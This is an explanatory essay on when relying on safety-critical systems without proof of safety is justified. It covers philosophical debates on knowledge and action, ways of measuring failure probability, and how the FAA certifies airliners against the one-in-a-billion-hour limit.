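# When Is It Justified to Rely on a Safety-Critical System Without Proof That It Is Safe?

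## What is at issue in relying on a system that might fail?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do comparable harm. Airliners, nuclear reactors and railway signals are the usual examples, and medicines raise much the same problem. Regulators approve them and the public uses them every day, although nobody can prove that they will not fail. How much evidence makes this reliance reasonable, and of what kind, is a question for engineering, law and epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justification.

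A passenger boards an airliner for a ten-hour flight. A regulator has certified the aircraft type, mechanics have inspected this aircraft, and others of the same model have flown the route for years. She believes she will arrive safely. She might have proof of this, be certain of it, know it, or only believe it on good grounds. These are different conditions, and arguments about safety go wrong when people confuse them.

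### Proof, certainty, knowledge and justified belief

Proof in the strict sense is a deduction from true premises, so its conclusion cannot be false. Neither the passenger nor the regulator has such a proof that an aircraft is safe, because a flock of birds could bring it down even if every inspection record were accurate.

Moon's *Certainty* distinguishes psychological certainty, roughly an extremely high degree of confidence, from epistemic certainty, a high degree of justification. A nervous flyer may have excellent evidence that the plane is safe and still feel unsure, while another passenger may feel no doubt without ever having considered the evidence. Descartes also wrote of "moral certainty", in one version a certainty "sufficient to regulate our behaviour". A belief can be morally certain in that sense and still be false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008)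 notes. Moral certainty is close to what a passenger wants, but it gives a regulator little guidance on how much evidence to collect.

Knowledge is at least a true, justified belief that is not true by luck. Philosophers dispute whether it also requires certainty. Peter Unger argued in 1975 that it does, and that we almost never have certainty, which would mean that hardly anyone knows anything. On his account, as Moon summarises it, a person with any trace of doubt is not really certain, just as a surface with a microscopic bump is not really flat. Jason Stanley replied that we can naturally describe a cautious man as knowing a politician's party while being somewhat uncertain of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it has become increasingly common to allow for knowledge without certainty. On this view, a person can know something even if their evidence makes it less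 than 100 percent probable.

On Unger's view, requiring people to know that a system is safe before they rely on it would rule out chairs as well as airliners, so nobody would learn anything about safety engineering from the result. The requirement is worth arguing about only if people often have knowledge.

A belief is justified when the evidence supports it well. A justified belief can still be false, as *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) notes. Suppose two passengers with identical evidence board two aircraft of the same type, and one aircraft lands while the other crashes. Both passengers had a justified belief that they would arrive, but at most one of them knew it. Whether a passenger knows therefore depends partly on how the flight turns out, which nobody can check before boarding.

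*The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) holds that only an omniscient being has access to truth, and that the most humans can aim for is a well-justified belief. Holloway and Johnson's *Reducing Our Ignorance*, which is about software on which lives depend, requires more: designers, operators and regulators should know that the system is safe. But Holloway and Johnson use "know" loosely. They observe that people in safety work say they "know" things that later turn out to be false, and they consider the philosophers' dispute over that usage irrelevant. So a philosopher who denies that we know a system is safe may agree about every fact of the case with an engineer who says we do, because they use the word differently.

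### Relying on something without believing in it

Someone relies on a system when they act in a way that will turn out badly if the system fails. A passenger relies on an aircraft once it leaves the ground, whether or not she feels confident in it.

Philosophers more often define reliance by what the person thinks. *On Defining “Reliance” and “Trust”* (de Fine Licht and Brülde, 2021) defines it as a three-place relation in which someone relies on a person or object to do something, as a climber relies on a rope to stay safe. The core of this relation is the climber's judgement that the rope makes staying safe more probable. The paper treats trust as a special case with a moral element, in which we take the other party to feel responsible, so nobody can trust a rope in this sense. In one example, a prisoner relies on a hostile guard to smuggle him out of a camp. He thinks his chances are slim,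 but the alternative is too horrible to contemplate.

The prisoner's choice may well be reasonable even though he would be foolish to believe that the guard will help. Alonso (2020), in *What is reliance?*, likewise argues that reliance is more closely tied to guiding action than ordinary belief is. Someone deciding whether to rely on a thing has to consider what happens if it fails and what else she could do. Two passengers could have the same evidence about the same aircraft, and it might be right for the one fleeing a flood to board but not for the one who could take a safe train.

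### "It will not fail" and "the chance of failure is low"

Suppose the passenger says, "This aircraft will not fail tonight," and an engineer says, "The chance that it fails tonight is below one in ten million." One claim can be true while the other is false. If the aircraft crashes, the passenger was wrong, but the engineer may still have been right, since events with a chance of one in ten million do occasionally happen. If it lands safely, the passenger was right, but the landing gives almost no support to the engineer's figure.

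The gap widens with the number of flights. Suppose each flight has exactly a one in ten million chance of failure and the worldwide fleet makes 30 million flights. The expected number of failures is three, and the probability of at least one is about 95 percent. A regulator can therefore consistently believe that any given flight is very unlikely to crash and that at least one aircraft in the fleet very likely will.

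Official wording sometimes blurs the two claims. In aviation, a catastrophic failure condition is one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. The rule that Rushby quotes requires such conditions to be "so unlikely that they are not anticipated to occur" in the whole operational life of all aircraft of one type. "So unlikely" describes a probability, while "not anticipated to occur" comes close to predicting that no such failure will happen. Holloway and Johnson point out that if "safe" means absolutely free from accidents, no one can truly call any system safe until it has gone out of service. They therefore revise their own demand to require that the system be acceptably free from accidents, and that the people responsible have the required level of confidence that it is.

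After that revision, "know that it is safe" has become "be confident enough that the risk is acceptable", and someone could accept the new version while rejecting the old one. But someone who thinks action requires knowledge can reply that the knowledge may be of a probability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* discusses a person who takes an umbrella because she thinks rain is 70 percent likely. She does not know that it will rain, but she may know that rain is 70 percent likely, and that could be her reason for acting. Similarly, the engineer might know that the chance of failure is below the limit without knowing that tonight's flight will arrive. Whether anyone knows this about an airliner depends on how people reach the figure and what kind of figure it is.

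### What a failure probability measures

Engineers express the chance of failure in two main ways, which are not interchangeable. They use a failure rate per hour for equipment that runs continuously, such as the computers that move an airliner's control surfaces. If dangerous failures occur once in 100 million hours on average, the chance of one during a ten-hour flight is about one in ten million.

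An engine's fire extinguisher is rarely needed. Engineers rate such equipment by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when someone needs it. If that probability is one in 1,000 and an engine catches fire once in a million flights, then a fire that the extinguisher fails to put out occurs once in a billion flights. One failure in every 1,000 hours would be far too high a rate for a flight-control computer, but a one in 1,000 probability of failure on demand may be adequate for the extinguisher because fires are rare.

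Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* why reliability is measured differently for systems in constant use and systems in rare use. When a system is in constant use, a dangerous failure may lead directly to an accident, so the relevant measure is how often it fails. A system in rare use can stay broken for a long time without anyone noticing, and the failure does no harm until the system is needed, such as in a fire. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets the boundary between the two types at one demand per year.

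Because some failures are hidden, the probability of failure on demand also depends on how often mechanics test the equipment. If a type of extinguisher goes dead once in 500 years of service on average, and mechanics test it every year, a dead one goes unnoticed for about six months. The probability of failure on demand is then half a year divided by 500 years, or one in 1,000. If mechanics tested the same extinguisher every two years, the probability would be about one in 500.

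A single probability can also hide where the uncertainty comes from. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance in the world, and epistemic uncertainty comes from our own ignorance. If we know that a mechanical part fails at random on one flight in 10,000, for example, our uncertainty about the next flight is purely aleatory. Even 10,000 flights without a failure would not change the probability that the part fails on the next one.

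Software gives an example of ignorance. Rushby describes a model, due to Strigini and Povyakalo, in which a program either contains a fault or does not, and only a faulty program can fail. The probability that it survives n flights is

p(n) = c + (1 − c)(1 − f)ⁿ

where c is our confidence that the program has no fault and f is the chance of failure on each flight if it has one. Put c at 90 percent and f at one in 1,000. The chance of failure on the next flight is a tenth of one in 1,000, which is one in 10,000, the same as for the mechanical part. (A little aleatory uncertainty remains inside f, since it is a matter of chance which flight triggers the fault.)

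The mechanical part has only about a one in 22,000 chance of completing 100,000 flights without a failure. The program has a 90 percent chance, because that is the probability that it is free of faults and so will never fail. We also learn much more about the program from experience. After 10,000 flights without a failure, the probability that it contains a fault of this kind drops from one in ten to about one in 200,000. Reporting only "one in 10,000 per flight" omits whether more evidence could change the number, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

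### Beliefs that are true by luck

Even if the passenger's belief is justified and the aircraft lands, she might not have known that it would. For a good part of the twentieth century, philosophers discussed a definition of knowledge as justified true belief, on which a person knows something if it is true, she believes it and she is justified in believing it. Textbooks usually credit the definition to Plato. Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, finds that English-language textbooks before the Second World War rarely tried to define knowledge, and traces the search for exact conditions for knowledge to British debates of the 1940s and 1950s.

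Bertrand Russell had already described a case that challenges the definition in a 1948 book. A man looks at a stopped clock just when its hands happen to show the right time. OpenStax's *Knowledge*, a textbook chapter, adds that the clock has a good reputation, so the man is justified in believing it. His belief is true and he has a good reason for it, yet Russell concluded that he "cannot be said to have knowledge". If he had looked ten minutes later, he would have had an equally good reason for a false belief.

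Gettier turned this sort of example into a general argument. In one of his two cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His inference is valid and his conclusion is true, but he plainly does not know it. Justified true belief is therefore not enough for knowledge, and philosophers have disagreed ever since about what else is needed.

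Suppose a mechanic reads an oil-pressure gauge that has stuck at "normal" and signs the aircraft off. The pressure really is normal, and the flight lands on time. Relying on luck did no harm to the people on board, but it matters to the airline, which will use the same gauge tomorrow, when the pressure may have dropped and the gauge will still read "normal".

Rushby has little patience with the finer points of this literature. He thinks an engineer would diagnose the stopped clock as a case of weak justification, because nobody considered that the clock might be broken. But he does take from the literature the idea of a defeater, which is information that would make a justified belief no longer justified. "The clock has stopped" is a defeater for the man's belief about the time, and "the gauge is stuck" is one for the mechanic's belief about the oil. The mechanic remains justified until someone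 tells him the gauge is stuck, but his justification is fragile because that information would destroy it.

In 1969, Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed defining knowledge as justified true belief for which no defeaters exist. Misleading information is a problem for this definition. In an example that Rushby repeats, we see Tom Grabit steal a library book. Unknown to us, his mother claims that Tom is away and that his identical twin was in the library. Her claim is a defeater because it would undermine our belief if we heard it, but she has dementia and there is no twin. We still seem to know that Tom took the book, so the definition has to exclude defeaters that further facts would defeat in turn, which risks an infinite regress. An airline that receives a false report of a cracked wing is in a similar position, except that it has to decide whether to fly before it learns that the report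 is false. Rushby leaves the regress to philosophers and bases his standard for engineers, indefeasibility, on the search for defeaters.

### The demand for knowledge

Some philosophers hold that a person should treat a proposition as a reason for acting only if she knows it. Applied to safety-critical systems, this view suggests that a person may rely on a system only if she knows that it is safe. Depending on the version of this knowledge requirement, she must know either that the system will not fail or that its chance of failure is below some limit. Either way, the requirement is stricter than requiring only a well-supported belief, since such a belief may be false, or true only by luck.

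If reliance requires knowing that a system is safe, do the engineering judgements that almost everyone accepts fail the test too? Someone who thinks they do can conclude either that we should not board airliners or that the requirement is too strict. The second conclusion rests on a parity argument, which holds that a standard must be wrong if it also condemns our reliance on the aircraft, bridges and medicines that we accept. People die when a standard is so lax that it lets dangerous systems into use, but a standard that nobody can meet keeps out good systems along with bad ones, or else officials quietly ignore it and it protects no one.

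## Does acting on a belief require knowing that it is true?

According to standard decision theory, a rational person acts on degrees of belief. She weighs the value of each possible outcome by how likely she thinks it is, and chooses the option with the highest total, or expected utility. The theory does not require her to know anything. Hawthorne and Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Action*, object that people do not judge one another this way. When someone walks down the wrong street or goes without health insurance, we say "you didn't know the restaurant was here" or "you don't know that you won't fall ill". They take this habit to reveal a norm of rational action, and much of the later debate about the knowledge requirement concerns their version of the requirement.

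### The lottery ticket and the needle

Suppose you hold a ticket in a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a $5,000 prize, and someone offers you a cent for it. You reason that the ticket will lose, so you should sell it, because a cent is better than nothing. Your premise has a 99.99 percent chance of being true, yet the reasoning is absurd. Hawthorne and Stanley think the most natural explanation is that you do not know that the ticket will lose.

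A lottery proposition is a claim supported only by long odds, such as the claim that your lottery ticket has lost. Many philosophers hold that nobody can know such a claim, however long the odds. Brown (2008) points out in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning* that reasoning from the premise that your ticket has lost would be fine if you had heard the result of the draw. You would then know that it had lost, even though announcers occasionally misread a number.

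Another of Hawthorne and Stanley's cases, closer to safety engineering, involves a doctor who uses a needle without knowing that it is safe. He seems negligent, and he cannot defend himself by saying that the needle turned out to be safe or that he felt very confident. They also describe a woman whose husband goes missing in a war. After five years she reasonably assumes that he is dead and remarries. He then returns from captivity and complains that she should not have remarried without knowing that he had died. Hawthorne and Stanley think he could fairly reject the excuse that her belief was justified.

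### What the norm requires

Hawthorne and Stanley's Action-Knowledge Principle is that people should treat only what they know as a reason for acting. Their Reason-Knowledge Principle adds that knowing a proposition p is also enough to treat it as a reason, provided the choice is p-dependent, meaning that the best option if p is true differs from the best option if p is false. For example, a doctor should use a needle if it is sterile and fetch another if it is not, so his choice depends on whether the needle is sterile but not on the colour of its box.

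Both principles concern a person's reasons for acting, and a person can do the right thing for a bad reason. If someone offers you five dollars for a lottery ticket with an expected return of two dollars, you should sell it, but not on the grounds that it will lose. Similarly, a surgeon may be right to perform a risky operation but wrong to do so on the grounds that the patient will not die.

### Excuses for people with bad luck

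Suppose the doctor takes a needle from a sealed packet marked "sterile", but a fault at the factory has left it contaminated. He does not know that the needle is safe, because it is contaminated. On Hawthorne and Stanley's view, he has broken the norm but has an excuse, since nobody could expect him to realise that he lacked knowledge. A doctor who is aware that he does not know whether the needle is clean has no such excuse. Hawthorne and Stanley argue that cases like the contaminated needle are no objection to the norm, because a person needs an excuse only if he has broken a norm.

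Many critics reply that people with good evidence and bad luck have done nothing that needs excusing. Brown describes a woman who checks a timetable online and leaves her office in time for the 12.20 express. A hacker has replaced the current timetable with last season's, which happens to list the same train. Her belief that there is a 12.20 express is justified, but it is true only by luck, so she does not know it. Brown thinks she was still right to rely on that belief. If her lunch companion later heard about the hacker, he would not tell her that she should have left earlier.

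In Brown's other example, a man sees potatoes on a shopping list at home, then stops at a shop for beer and does not buy any potatoes. His children wrote the list as a game, but by coincidence the family really has run out. If it is improper to act on a belief that is only luckily true, he could defend himself by saying that he did not know they were out, but that defence would be ridiculous. Excuses may explain why we do not blame people who act on such beliefs, but they do not explain why we blame someone who fails to act on one.

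Boyd, in *Assertion, Practical Reasoning, and Epistemic Separabilism*, defends the distinction between breaking a norm and deserving criticism for it. We accept that someone can do a morally wrong act without being to blame, for example by causing avoidable pain when he had good reason to expect a different result. This fits the contaminated needle well, since a patient may have been harmed, but it fits the woman on the train much less well because it is hard to say what she did wrong.

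Mueller (2021), in *The knowledge norm of apt practical reasoning*, argues that apt reasoning requires knowledge. He compares reasoning to archery, where a shot is apt if it hits the target because it was skilful. Suppose Jason goes to the fridge for the milk he bought last night. A burglar has stolen it, but a roommate has since put another carton there. Jason reasoned skilfully but found milk by luck, so his reasoning was not apt. Mueller accepts that Jason may still rationally act without knowledge. This seems the right verdict on the train passenger as well, but it gives up the claim that people may act only on what they know.

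### Knowing something and still having to check

Brown describes a case in which knowledge does not seem to be enough for action. A surgeon examines a patient in the morning and finds that the left kidney is diseased. That afternoon, with the patient anaesthetised, she reads through the notes. A student asks whether she even knows which kidney it is. A nurse answers that of course she knows, but that she should not operate before checking, given what it would be like to remove the wrong one.

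The nurse's answer makes sense because two people can both know something while one has better grounds for it. Suppose one filmgoer reads in the newspaper that a film starts at seven, and another reads the same listing and also calls the cinema. Both know when the film starts, but only the second could rule out a late change to the programme. Brown concludes that people sometimes need less than knowledge to act on a belief and sometimes more, depending on the situation.

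Bets make the problem worse for Hawthorne and Stanley, who assign probability 1 to whatever a person knows. Liz knows that she was born in England. Someone offers her a bet in which she wins £1 if she was and loses her home if she was not. It would be irrational to accept, but on their theory she should, because she has no chance of losing.

They suggest that Liz may stop knowing where she was born once her home depends on it. But they admit that this does not help with bets at extreme odds and low stakes, such as Brown's example of a bet in which Liz stands to win a million millionths of a penny or lose £3. They also suggest that accepting this bet could be correct and still reveal a bad habit, since Liz would accept similar bets when she only seemed to know. Brown replies that if such mistakes could easily happen, Liz does not know where she was born, and if they are rare, a habit that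 occasionally loses her £3 is not much of a vice. This reply seems to leave little of the defence in the £3 case.

### Knowing the chance instead

Suppose you are driving to a restaurant and come to a fork in the road. You have no map or telephone, but you think the restaurant is somewhat more likely to be on the left. Turning left is plainly rational, although you do not know that the restaurant is there. Hawthorne and Stanley agree that you should turn left, but they say you should not treat "the restaurant is on the left" as your reason, because you do not know it. Your reason can instead be that the restaurant is more likely to be on the left, if you know that, just as a known 70 percent chance of rain can be your reason for taking an umbrella.

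"Chance" here means epistemic probability, which is how likely something is given everything a person knows. If three of the five people you asked pointed left, the chance that left is correct might be 60 percent for you. You could also act directly on the fact that three of the five pointed left. This second option is meant to answer the objection that children can act sensibly under uncertainty without having the concept of chance.

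In a 2007 blog post, *Should one act only upon what one knows?*, Schwarz doubts that people always know even the chances. Mary is looking for Fred in a park and turns left because she sees a man there who looks exactly like Fred's friend Ted. If the man is not Ted, Mary based her estimate of the chances on something she did not know, but turning left was still sensible. One could say that she acted on how things looked to her, which she did know. Schwarz thinks the knowledge norm is then no longer interesting, because her evidence alone justifies her choice. Stanley replied in the comments that decision theory concerns what Mary ought to do, while the knowledge norm concerns what may count as her reason for doing it.

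The appeal to chances also makes the knowledge requirement much easier to meet. If the doctor knows only that the chance of contamination is one in a million, he breaks no norm by using the needle, even if it turns out to be contaminated. If knowing that the risk is low is enough, then people can also meet the requirement when they rely on a certified system without knowing that it is safe.

The weaker requirement, that a person know the risk is low, still rules out some actions. A doctor who took his one-in-a-million estimate from a falsified test report does not know that the risk is low, even if the estimate is right. As Hawthorne and Stanley observe about the restaurant case, people in everyday life who do not know something seldom have evidence that makes it almost certain. So a doctor who picks up a needle without knowing whether it is safe probably does not know that the risk is tiny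 either.

### Reasoning from premises known to be false

Scientists and engineers often calculate with laws that they know are only approximately true. *Rational action without knowledge (and vice versa)* (Gao 2016) describes Mary, who has to work out quickly how much fuel a lunar module needs to reach the moon and return. She knows General Relativity, which is assumed to be true, but has no time to use it, so she uses Newton's laws, which she believes to be false but close enough. One of her premises is that force equals mass times acceleration. She does not know this, because it is false, and she does not even believe it. Her case therefore counts equally against the view that acting on a premise requires knowing it and the view that it requires justified belief instead.

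Gao calls Mary's attitude "acceptance", which means treating a proposition as true for a practical purpose. The case also suggests that knowing a proposition is not always enough to make acting on it reasonable. If Mary has only twenty seconds, it would be unreasonable for her to reason from General Relativity, even though she knows it is true.

A defender of the norm could say that Mary is actually relying on the proposition that Newton's laws are accurate enough for this trip, which she knows. Gao replies that this proposition need not appear in Mary's reasoning, but allows that her believing it helps make it reasonable for her to use the laws. That belief matters because an engineer who used the same laws to design a particle collider, where the errors would be too large, would deserve criticism. Mary can use premises she does not know to be true, provided she has good grounds for thinking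 that the error is small.

### Justified belief and expected utility as rivals

Some philosophers hold that a justified belief is enough to act on. Their best argument comes from cases of bad luck. If two people each have the same evidence that there is milk in their fridge, they seem to reason equally well even if a burglar has emptied one of the fridges. A person deciding what to do can examine her evidence, but she cannot separately check whether her belief is true by luck.

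Littlejohn (2009), in *Must We Act Only on What We Know?*, proposes that a belief we act on must be both justified and true. In one example, Audrey repays a ten-dollar debt while travelling through an area full of counterfeit notes. Her notes are genuine, but she does not know that she has repaid the debt, because she could easily have been carrying fakes. Littlejohn sees nothing wrong with her reasoning. He thinks people go wrong either by bringing about a bad result or by showing too little concern about whether they do, and Audrey did neither.

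The lottery is a problem for these views. If you are justified in believing that your ticket will lose, and it does lose, these views seem to permit you to sell it for a cent. Littlejohn argues that a lack of knowledge cannot explain why selling is wrong. Suppose you go to meet Hannah at the restaurant where she plans to eat. You are unaware that she has a lottery ticket and would celebrate somewhere grander if she won. If nobody can know lottery propositions, you do not know where she will eat, yet there is nothing wrong with going to the restaurant. The example weakens the case for the knowledge norm, but Littlejohn concedes that we may not know why selling the ticket for a cent is unreasonable.

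Expected utility easily explains why a cent is too little for a one in 10,000 chance of $5,000, since that chance is worth 50 cents. By the same reasoning, the driver should turn left, and Liz should refuse the bets provided she is slightly less than certain where she was born.

But if a doctor is recklessly certain that a dirty needle is clean, using the needle will maximise expected utility by his own estimate. Schwarz says we should blame such people for their confidence, not for acting on it. That is reasonable, but a theory of rational action then also needs to explain when confidence is well founded, which calculating expected utility does not do.

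Hawthorne and Stanley propose combining the two approaches by calculating expected utility from what a person knows. Fassio and Gao (2021), in *Do we really need a knowledge-based decision theory?*, argue that this combination has the same kinds of problems as other decision theories and none of their advantages. Rich (2021) defends the knowledge norm and questions expected utility theory. The theory is controversial, and she argues that it is especially poorly motivated for someone who already accepts the norm.

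### One pump in two buildings

Suppose a caretaker is 99 percent confident that a drainage pump works, because it ran normally last month. Testing it would take $20 worth of her time and would reveal any fault early enough for a free repair under warranty. She should rely on the pump without testing it if

(1 − p) × L < C

where p is her confidence that it works, L is the loss if it fails and C is the cost of the test.

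If the pump protects a garden shed and a failure would do $500 of damage, relying on it untested has an expected cost of 1 percent of $500, or $5. That is less than the cost of the test, so she should not test it. If an identical pump protects a hospital's electrical room and a failure would do $1 million of damage, the expected cost is $10,000, so she should test it. The same evidence makes her 99 percent confident in each pump, which is enough for the shed, where she needs to be more than 96 percent confident, but not for the hospital, where she needs to be more than 99.998 percent confident.

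Philosophers who agree about what the caretaker should do may still disagree about what she knows. On Brown's view, she may know in both buildings that the pump works, but at the hospital she needs more than knowledge to rely on it. Other philosophers think the difference in stakes can change whether she knows.

### When stakes affect knowledge

In *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, Fantl and McGrath (2002) compare two people about to board a train in Boston. One is going to Providence to see friends and would mildly prefer an express. A stranger tells him that the train stops at all the small stations, including Foxboro, and he has no reason to ask anyone else. The other person's career depends on reaching Foxboro soon. She hears the same thing from a stranger but ought to check further. Fantl and McGrath conclude that two people can have the same evidence for a proposition while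 only one is justified in believing it.

They later defended a similar principle about knowledge, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If you know something that is relevant to what you should do, it is proper for you to act on it. By this principle, the caretaker does not know that the hospital pump works, because it is not proper for her to act on that proposition. At the shed, she might know that the pump works on the same evidence. The view that practical stakes can affect whether someone knows something is called pragmatic encroachment.

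Oddly, the caretaker could then lose knowledge by walking from the shed to the hospital, without forgetting or learning anything about pumps. Hawthorne and Stanley, who are open to a version of the view, think that skipping the check is irrational because she does not know that the pump works, whereas Fantl and McGrath think that she does not know because skipping the check is irrational. Weinshtock Saadon (2023) argues in *Knowledge and Action* that the claim that rational action requires knowledge and the claim that knowledge is enough for it cannot both be true, because they support opposite orders of explanation.

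Brown's account avoids the odd consequence because the caretaker's knowledge stays the same as she walks between the buildings. But if Brown is right, we cannot tell whether someone may rely on a system just from the fact that they know it is safe.

### When stakes affect how much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists have to consider how serious a mistake would be when they decide whether to accept a hypothesis. We would demand stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug could kill people. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

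Pragmatic encroachment is a claim about what a person knows or is justified in believing, and it usually concerns the stakes for that person. Rudner's argument is about the decision to accept a hypothesis, and the stakes he has in mind are moral and may involve other people. One can agree with him and still think that knowledge depends only on evidence and truth. The drug inspector and the buckle inspector might have equally good evidence, but it might be enough to approve only the buckles.

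Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists do not need to accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had already answered this suggestion. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99 percent, which might also be wrong.

The same difficulty affects people who act on knowledge of chances. When failure would be very harmful, it can be hard to know even that the risk is low enough. At the shed, the caretaker needs only a rough estimate, because any confidence above 96 percent leads to the same choice. At the hospital, she would need to distinguish a pump that is 99.99 percent likely to work from one that is 99.999 percent likely, and she could learn almost nothing about that difference from a month of normal running.

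## How is an airliner approved without proof that it is safe?

Before a new airliner carries passengers, its manufacturer has to show that each failure that could destroy it will occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. That rate is far too low to measure by testing, so the manufacturer faces a harder version of the hospital caretaker's problem.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an airliner's design by issuing a type certificate. The current rules for an airliner's systems, such as its flight controls and electronics, come from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect in September 2024. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one way to comply with them. The circular does not have the force of law, so a manufacturer may propose another method.

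### From a list of failures to a certificate

Engineers begin with what the aircraft has to do, such as steer, hold cabin pressure and stop on the runway. For each function, they ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked wrongly, alone or together with other failures. They define each resulting failure condition by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it, so one condition can have many causes. Engineers then classify each condition by severity, which determines how often it is allowed to occur.

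| Failure condition | Typical effect | Limit in words | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
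| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

A condition classed as hazardous is allowed to be 100 times as likely as one classed as catastrophic, so manufacturers and regulators argue about the boundary. Canada's regulator proposed that any failure that kills someone should count as catastrophic. The FAA declined because this would depart from established practice and from the European definition. It also dropped a draft note defining a "small number" of fatal injuries as one, after Boeing, Airbus and others called the note too restrictive.

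Next, engineers have to show that the design meets each limit. They work upwards from the parts, asking how each could fail and what would follow. They also work downwards from each serious failure condition, drawing a tree of the combinations of failures that could cause it. They can then calculate the probability of the condition from the failure rates of the parts. Where necessary, they check the predicted effects with tests on the ground, in a simulator or in flight. For simple, conventional equipment, they may be able to argue from experience with similar designs instead.

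Suppose an aircraft crashes only if a main valve and its backup both fail, and nobody notices a failed backup until the next inspection. If inspections keep the chance that the backup has failed to one in 1,000, the main valve may fail no more than once in a million hours to keep such crashes to one in a billion hours (10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹). If the main valve fails once in 100,000 hours, mechanics have to inspect the backup ten times as often. The manufacturer writes these inspections into the aircraft's mandatory maintenance programme, so the approval depends on airlines carrying them out.

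The limit applies to the average risk over all flights, so some flights can exceed it. If an aircraft takes off with a failed backup and its main valve fails once in a million hours, the risk on that flight is 1,000 times the limit. The 2024 rule therefore adds requirements for catastrophic conditions that need only two failures, one of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that further protection is impractical, that the chance of the hidden failure is at most one in 1,000, and that the remaining risk after the hidden failure is at most about 10⁻⁵ per hour. After a Lauda Air aircraft crashed in Thailand because a thrust reverser deployed in flight, engineers added protection so that the same accident would require three failures instead of two.

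The calculation's accuracy depends on its inputs, and the FAA acknowledges that component failure rates are usually too imprecise to give accurate results. It asks for cautious assumptions to compensate. The agency also considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to pilots' mistakes. Analysts may assume that pilots respond correctly to a failure if they would recognise it and the response is not too demanding. In 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Congress told the agency to emphasise clear documentation of pilots' response times.

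These limits do not cover some dangers, such as engine rotors that burst through their casing. Separate rules also apply to the structure of a wing, which must withstand the greatest load that engineers expect in service multiplied by a safety factor, usually 1.5.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has its own version of the rule, with the same kinds of severity classes and probability limits. It adopted requirements for hidden failures in January 2020, and the FAA brought its wording close to the European text in 2024, since manufacturers often need approval from both. Some differences remain. For example, the European rule uses the term "redundancy" where the American one uses "fault tolerance", a term that leaves designers more freedom.

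### Where the one-in-a-billion limit comes from

British regulators derived the limit from an accident rate. According to the FAA, when they were certifying Concorde in the 1960s they took the probability of a severe accident to be about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that 10 percent of these accidents resulted from the design of aircraft systems. They concluded that a new aircraft's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours:

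10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷

This was a budget for all catastrophic failure conditions together. Analysing every one of them to check the total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 such conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The FAA adopted this approach in 1982 and has kept the number ever since.

The estimate that systems cause 10 percent of accidents has some later support. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009), a study of how the FAA certifies aircraft, cites a review of major accidents between 1982 and 1991. Failures of the aircraft's design or systems caused 12.5 percent of those with a known cause. The figure of 100 conditions, however, was an assumption made for convenience. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic conditions, all exactly at the limit, would reach three times the budget.

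The FAA now defends the number on the grounds that aircraft certified with it have been acceptably safe in service. But those aircraft also had to meet the agency's design rules. Their safety record is a good reason to keep the whole method, but it gives less support to the number itself, because a limit of 10⁻⁸ with the same design rules might have produced a similar record.

### How many failures the limit allows

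Suppose an airliner sells well, and 5,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years. Together they fly

5,000 × 3,000 × 25 = 3.75 × 10⁸ hours

For one failure condition exactly at the limit, the expected number of occurrences is 0.375, and the chance of at least one is about 31 percent. For 100 such conditions, the expected number of catastrophic failures is 37.5.

Yet the rule requires that each such condition be "not anticipated to occur" in the life of the whole fleet. That description is defensible for a single condition, which will probably never occur, but plainly false of the 100 conditions taken together. The rule is consistent only because it applies to each condition separately.

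The total of 37.5 is the British budget of one accident in ten million hours, applied to 375 million hours of flying. A less popular type that flew only a million hours in all would have an expected total of 0.1. The numerical limit is a rate, so the number of failures it allows grows with the fleet, while the phrase "not anticipated to occur" applies regardless of fleet size. The two can conflict even over a single condition, because the FAA may accept a result up to three times the limit as being "on the order of" 10⁻⁹. In the large fleet, a condition at three times the limit has about a two in three chance of occurring at least once.

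The figure of 37.5 assumes that every condition is exactly at the limit, so it should not be read as a forecast. Many conditions may be far below the limit, and cautious assumptions can make the calculated risk higher than the real one. The FAA says its numbers are not accident-rate goals or expectations, and it treats meeting them as some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough. If experience shows that a catastrophic failure can occur, a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not sufficient for approval, so a manufacturer cannot use the calculation to argue that a few such failures are acceptable.

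### Why no single failure may be catastrophic

Designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and make sure that the failure is not catastrophic. This rule forbids a design in which the failure of one valve would bring down the aircraft, even if the manufacturer calculates that the valve fails once in ten billion hours, which is ten times better than the limit requires. The principle is older than the numerical limits. The Concorde standard set no number for individual catastrophic conditions, and relied on the principle together with the overall budget.

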